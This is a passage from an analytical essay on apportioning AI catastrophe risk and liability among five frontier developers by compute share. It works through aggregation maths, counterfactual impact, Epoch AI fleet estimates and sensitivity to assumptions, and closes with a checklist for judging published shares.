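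P = 1 − (1 − p(1)) × (1 − p(2)) × (1 − p(3))

If three developers' separate chances of causing a catastrophe are 3, 2 and 1 percent, the total chance is 5.9 percent, so adding them to get 6 is almost right. If the chances are 50, 30 and 20 percent, the total is 72 percent instead of 100, because in some cases more than one developer would have caused a catastrophe.

Using rates instead of probabilities avoids the problem. Let r(i) be the rate at which developer i's models cause catastrophes, for instance 0.03 per year. Independent rates can be added. If the rates are constant and sum to R, the chance of at least one catastrophe within a year is 1 − e^(−R), and the chance that the first catastrophe comes from developer i is r(i)/R.

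The most favourable interpretation of a developer's compute share is the chance that the first catastrophe, whenever it happens, will come from its models. The two are equal if each developer's rate of causing catastrophes is proportional to its compute, however high the total risk is. This requires the exponent *a* to be 1 and safeguards to be equally good everywhere, but it doesn't require compute to add up across companies.

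It also needs the risks to be independent, and there are good reasons to doubt this. Developers use similar training methods, so the same hidden flaw could make all their models fail under the same conditions. They also compete, and each may take risks it wouldn't take alone. The table uses invented numbers to show how this can affect two developers with equal compute.

| Relationship between the risks | Total risk | Fall in risk if one developer disappears | Sum of the two falls |
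|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, 3% each | 5.9% | 2.9 points | 5.8 points |
| The same flaw, so both fail together, 3% | 3% | 0 points | 0 points |
| A race: 1% for either alone, 6% for both | 6% | 5 points | 10 points |

Each developer has 50 percent of the compute in all three cases, and since the developers are identical, the Shapley value also gives each of them half. An equal split seems a fair way to divide liability, but it doesn't show that removing one developer would leave the risk unchanged in the second case and eliminate most of it in the third.

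### A share and the difference a developer makes

As the last column of the table shows, the differences that developers make don't have to add up to the total. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* gives the example of a debater who wins by two votes to one. The debater and each of the two judges in the majority could have changed the result, so three people each made the whole difference to one victory.

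This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to divide damages among companies. If a catastrophe followed from the race in the table and each company paid according to the difference it made, each would owe five sixths, and the victims would collect 167 percent of the damages. If it followed from the shared flaw, neither company would owe anything. A rule for dividing costs needs shares that add up to 100 percent. Parfit's objection doesn't show otherwise, because it is about how people should decide what to do.

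A company deciding whether to start or stop building frontier models, or an investor deciding whether to fund it, needs to know how much the decision would change catastrophic risk. Compute share can be a badly misleading measure of this, because a developer's chips would still be available to others if it shut down. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips, and the owners would find other customers.

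If developer C closed and the other two took over its 20 units in proportion to their own compute, A would have 62.5 units and B would have 37.5. The total risk would stay the same if each developer's danger is proportional to its compute. It would fall by 18 percent if danger grows with the square root of compute, and rise by 40 percent if it grows with the square. In that last case, C's existence lowers the total risk, even though C has a fifth of the compute and could cause a catastrophe itself.

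The climate calculations leave out this kind of replacement. When Callahan and Mankin remove Chevron's emissions, they hold everything else constant, including how much oil other companies sell. Their method measures the physical effect of the emissions, not the effect of Chevron's existence, which would be much harder to estimate and might be a lot smaller.

Any developer can claim that its rivals would use its chips less carefully. The claim may be true, but it suits the company making it, and outsiders have little way to check it. If courts accepted it as a defence, every developer in a competitive industry could use it, and none would have to pay damages. Under the DES ruling, a company could escape liability by showing that it couldn't have made the pills, but not by showing that a competitor would have sold the same ones.

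## A worked estimate for five developers

Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025 are enough to complete one calculation. They cover all of each developer's chips, including those that ran models for customers, so they give a share of computing capacity rather than of training compute.

Training compute would suit the purpose better, but outsiders know too little about it. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, writes that outside estimates for individual models can be off by a factor of 30, and that half of the models have no estimate. Most of the models without estimates are frontier models. By comparison, the widest 90 percent interval among the five fleet estimates, Meta's, spans a factor of 2.7.

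### Plain shares

In thousands of H100-equivalents, the medians are 1,743 for OpenAI, 1,583 for Google DeepMind, 1,190 for Anthropic, 996 for Meta and 615 for SpaceXAI. They add up to 6,127. Anthropic's share is therefore

1,190 / 6,127 = 19.4%

The same division gives OpenAI 28 percent, DeepMind 26, Meta 16 and SpaceXAI 10. Epoch AI's methodology page lists a slightly higher median for SpaceXAI, 635,000, but using it changes none of these rounded percentages.

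Epoch AI counts the chips that cloud companies use to serve Anthropic's models, but probably not the ones Microsoft uses to serve OpenAI's. Treating the two companies alike lowers Anthropic's share by about one percentage point, to 18 percent. That holds whether we remove the cloud companies' chips from Anthropic's total, where they were roughly 10 percent, or add Microsoft's chips to OpenAI's total, at the high estimate of 25 percent.

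These medians are the latest that cover all five companies, but the fleets have changed a lot since December 2025. Anthropic has rented Colossus 1, and Amazon added around 200,000 H100-equivalents in the first half of 2026 at the Indiana campus it built for Anthropic. Nobody has published mid-2026 figures for OpenAI, DeepMind or Meta, so the whole calculation can't be updated.

### Sampling all five fleets together

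Anthropic's share ranges from 15 to 26 percent when its estimate varies across its 90 percent interval and the other four developers' estimates stay at their medians. SpaceXAI's share ranges only from 9 to 11 percent under the same test.

But all five estimates can be wrong at once, and the effect on Anthropic's share depends on whether they are wrong in the same direction. Its share would be 20 percent if every fleet were at the bottom of its interval or if every fleet were at the top. It would be 33 percent if Anthropic's fleet were at the top and the other four at the bottom, and 11 percent if the positions were reversed.

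None of these combinations is at all likely. To find a realistic range, one can simulate the five fleets together:

1. Draw one random value for each input that several estimates depend on, such as the time it takes to install chips, and use it for every developer it affects.
2. Draw the inputs that concern only one developer, such as the fraction of Google's chips that DeepMind uses.
3. Calculate the five fleets, add them up and divide each by the total.
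4. Repeat this thousands of times, then take the 5th and 95th percentiles of each developer's share.

Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) describes a similar method for the fleets, with a separate model for each developer. The published intervals don't show how errors in one developer's estimate relate to errors in another's, but the code is public, so a researcher could link the models.

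One can approximate the range for each share by assuming that the size of each fleet follows a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale) and that the errors are independent. Anthropic's share then has a 90 percent range of about 14 to 26 percent. SpaceXAI's range widens to 8 to 12 percent, because most of the uncertainty in its share comes from the size of everyone else's fleet.

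Independence is a poor assumption, though, because the estimates for Google, Meta and OpenAI all depend on how long chips take to install. If the delay was two quarters, the long end of Epoch AI's range, Google would have had 55 percent of its chips running instead of 69 percent, and Meta 62 percent instead of 74. OpenAI's fleet would have had about 17 percent less capacity for the same power, because fewer of its chips would have been the newest kind. Together these changes would lower DeepMind's share from 26 to 24 percent. A simulation that drew a separate delay for each company could give Google the long delay and leave the other two unchanged, which would lower DeepMind's share to 22 percent.

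The estimates for two developers can also be wrong in opposite directions. Google rents chips to Anthropic, so if it rents out more than outsiders think, Anthropic's fleet may be larger than estimated and DeepMind's smaller.

Independent sampling puts Anthropic's fleet ahead of OpenAI's in about 8 percent of draws. Yet Epoch AI considers it almost certain that OpenAI had significantly more compute, partly because it had raised about 50 percent more money. A good simulation would make those draws much rarer, which would lower the top of Anthropic's range and raise the bottom of OpenAI's.

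### Applying R&D fractions

OpenAI used about half of its compute for R&D in 2025, and Anthropic spent about 60 percent of its compute budget on R&D. Multiplying each developer's fleet by its fraction gives about 870,000 H100-equivalents of R&D compute for OpenAI and 710,000 for Anthropic. Anthropic has 45 percent of the two developers' combined R&D compute, compared with 41 percent of their combined fleets. This estimate assumes that a dollar bought as much capacity for research as for serving customers, and that the full-year split still held in December.

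The only evidence for DeepMind is indirect. Epoch AI thinks Alphabet's spending on shared research weakly suggests that DeepMind used on the order of 1 million H100-equivalents for R&D at the end of 2025. If so, DeepMind had 39 percent of the three companies' R&D compute, OpenAI had 34 percent and Anthropic had 28 percent, even though OpenAI has a larger fleet than DeepMind.

Meta and SpaceXAI have published no such split. If both used 70 percent of their compute for R&D, which is only a guess, the five shares would be 23 percent for OpenAI, 27 for DeepMind, 19 for Anthropic, 19 for Meta and 12 for SpaceXAI. With any figure from 50 to 90 percent for those two, Anthropic's share would be between 18 and 21 percent.

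Leaving out safety research makes little difference. Subtracting the 6 percent that EconoTimes reported for Anthropic lowers Anthropic's share by about one percentage point, even if we subtract nothing for the other companies.

The available data aren't enough to narrow the estimate further, to final training runs. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* covers OpenAI and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI, and the fraction of R&D compute that goes to final runs isn't the same for all three. Suppose that fraction is 10 percent at either Anthropic or OpenAI and 30 percent at the other. Anthropic's share of their combined final training compute would be 71 percent if Anthropic had the higher fraction, and 21 percent if OpenAI did.

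### A hypothetical six-month lead

Suppose Anthropic's training methods were six months ahead of everyone else's. At the sixfold yearly improvement that Ho and colleagues estimated, the lead would multiply the value of its compute by

6^(1/2) ≈ 2.4

With the assumed efficiency lead, Anthropic's effective fleet would be about 2.9 million H100-equivalents, and its share would rise from 19 to 37 percent. The lead is hypothetical because no outsider has measured how Anthropic's efficiency compares with its competitors'.

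Better training methods arguably do nothing for chips that serve customers, so the factor could be applied to R&D compute alone. This also gives Anthropic 37 percent, but it counts some research twice.

Much smaller leads would change the ranking. At the same rate of improvement, Anthropic would need to be about two and a half months ahead of OpenAI to make up for its smaller fleet. DeepMind would need a lead of about three weeks, and SpaceXAI seven months. Outsiders can't measure a lead of three weeks, so the plain shares are very weak evidence of whether OpenAI or DeepMind has more effective compute.

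The estimate also depends on how fast efficiency grows. With a six-month lead, Anthropic's share would be 31 percent if efficiency grew 3.5× a year and 52 percent if it grew 20×.

### Changing the exponent

The plain shares assume that a, the exponent relating danger to compute, is 1. To test other values, raise each fleet to the power a before dividing. With a = 2, Anthropic's share is

1,190² / (1,743² + 1,583² + 1,190² + 996² + 615²) = 17%

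OpenAI's share rises to 36 percent and SpaceXAI's falls to 5 percent. With a = 0.5, the shares move closer together, to 24 percent for OpenAI and 14 percent for SpaceXAI.

Anthropic's share hardly changes with the exponent a because its fleet is close to the average of the five. The exponent matters much more for the largest and smallest fleets. OpenAI comes out as 8 times as dangerous as SpaceXAI if a is 2, but only 1.7 times if a is 0.5.

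In the model Tadepalli uses, the exponent of 0.45 on R&D compute describes how fast research goes. It doesn't necessarily apply to risk, because a company whose research goes twice as fast may not build models that are twice as dangerous.

### The results side by side

Every figure in this table is a percentage of the five developers' total. Each row except the last two changes one thing from the plain shares.

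| Assumption | OpenAI | DeepMind | Anthropic | Meta | SpaceXAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fleet shares | 28 | 26 | 19 | 16 | 10 |
| One fleet varied at a time | 22–33 | 18–36 | 15–26 | 11–24 | 9–11 |
| All five varied independently (approximate) | 21–36 | 17–36 | 14–26 | 10–25 | 8–12 |
| R&D compute only, partly guessed | 23 | 27 | 19 | 19 | 12 |
| Anthropic six months ahead | 22 | 20 | 37 | 13 | 8 |
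| OpenAI six months ahead | 49 | 18 | 14 | 12 | 7 |
| a = 0.5 | 24 | 23 | 20 | 18 | 14 |
| a = 2 | 36 | 30 | 17 | 12 | 5 |
| Anthropic six months ahead, a = 2 | 20 | 16 | 55 | 6 | 2 |
| OpenAI six months ahead, a = 2 | 77 | 11 | 6 | 4 | 2 |

The shares depend most on the assumption about a technical lead. A six-month lead would add 11 percentage points to SpaceXAI's share and about 21 to OpenAI's, with the other three in between. For each of the five, that is a larger effect than uncertainty about its own fleet or either exponent has. The effect is this large partly because the assumed lead is six months. With a two-month lead, Anthropic's share would be 25 percent, which is within the range produced by uncertainty about how many chips each company has.

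The assumptions also compound. With a = 2 and the same chips in both cases, Anthropic's share is 55 percent if Anthropic has the lead and 6 percent if OpenAI does. If the total chance of a catastrophe is 6 percent, Anthropic contributes 3.3 percentage points in the first case and 0.4 in the second, compared with 1.2 using the plain share.

Better chip counts would therefore help less than one might expect. If all five companies published exact counts, only the second and third rows of the table would become single figures.

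### A checklist for published shares

Anyone who comes across a figure like "this company is responsible for 19 percent of the risk" can check it against six points.

1. What the share counts. It could be whole fleets, R&D, final training runs or the largest single run, and the same rule should apply to every company. For fleets, the conversion between chips matters too. Epoch AI, for example, has to use 16-bit speed for chips that don't support 8-bit arithmetic. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish their conversion ratios along with an estimate of their error rate.
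2. The date. All the figures should describe the same moment. Combining SpaceXAI's mid-2026 fleet of about 1.1 million H100-equivalents with the other four fleets of December 2025 would raise its share from 10 to 17 percent, mostly because the others had half a year less to grow. Company boundaries change as well. SpaceX bought Cursor in 2026, and Epoch AI will probably count the two teams' compute together in future.
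3. The total. A share is hard to interpret without a list of who is in the total and a reason for leaving the others out.
4. The intervals. A range for a company's fleet is not a range for its share, which also depends on everyone else's fleet. The estimate should explain which errors the companies have in common. If it gives no interval at all, differences of a few points between companies probably mean nothing.
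5. The corrections. An adjustment for algorithms, RL or inference needs evidence about each developer, since a correction for only one of them can double its share. It also shouldn't count the same research twice.
6. The link to risk. A plain compute share assumes that a is 1 and that every developer's safeguards are equally good. If the estimate offers no argument for these two assumptions, it is a share of compute and should be labelled as one.
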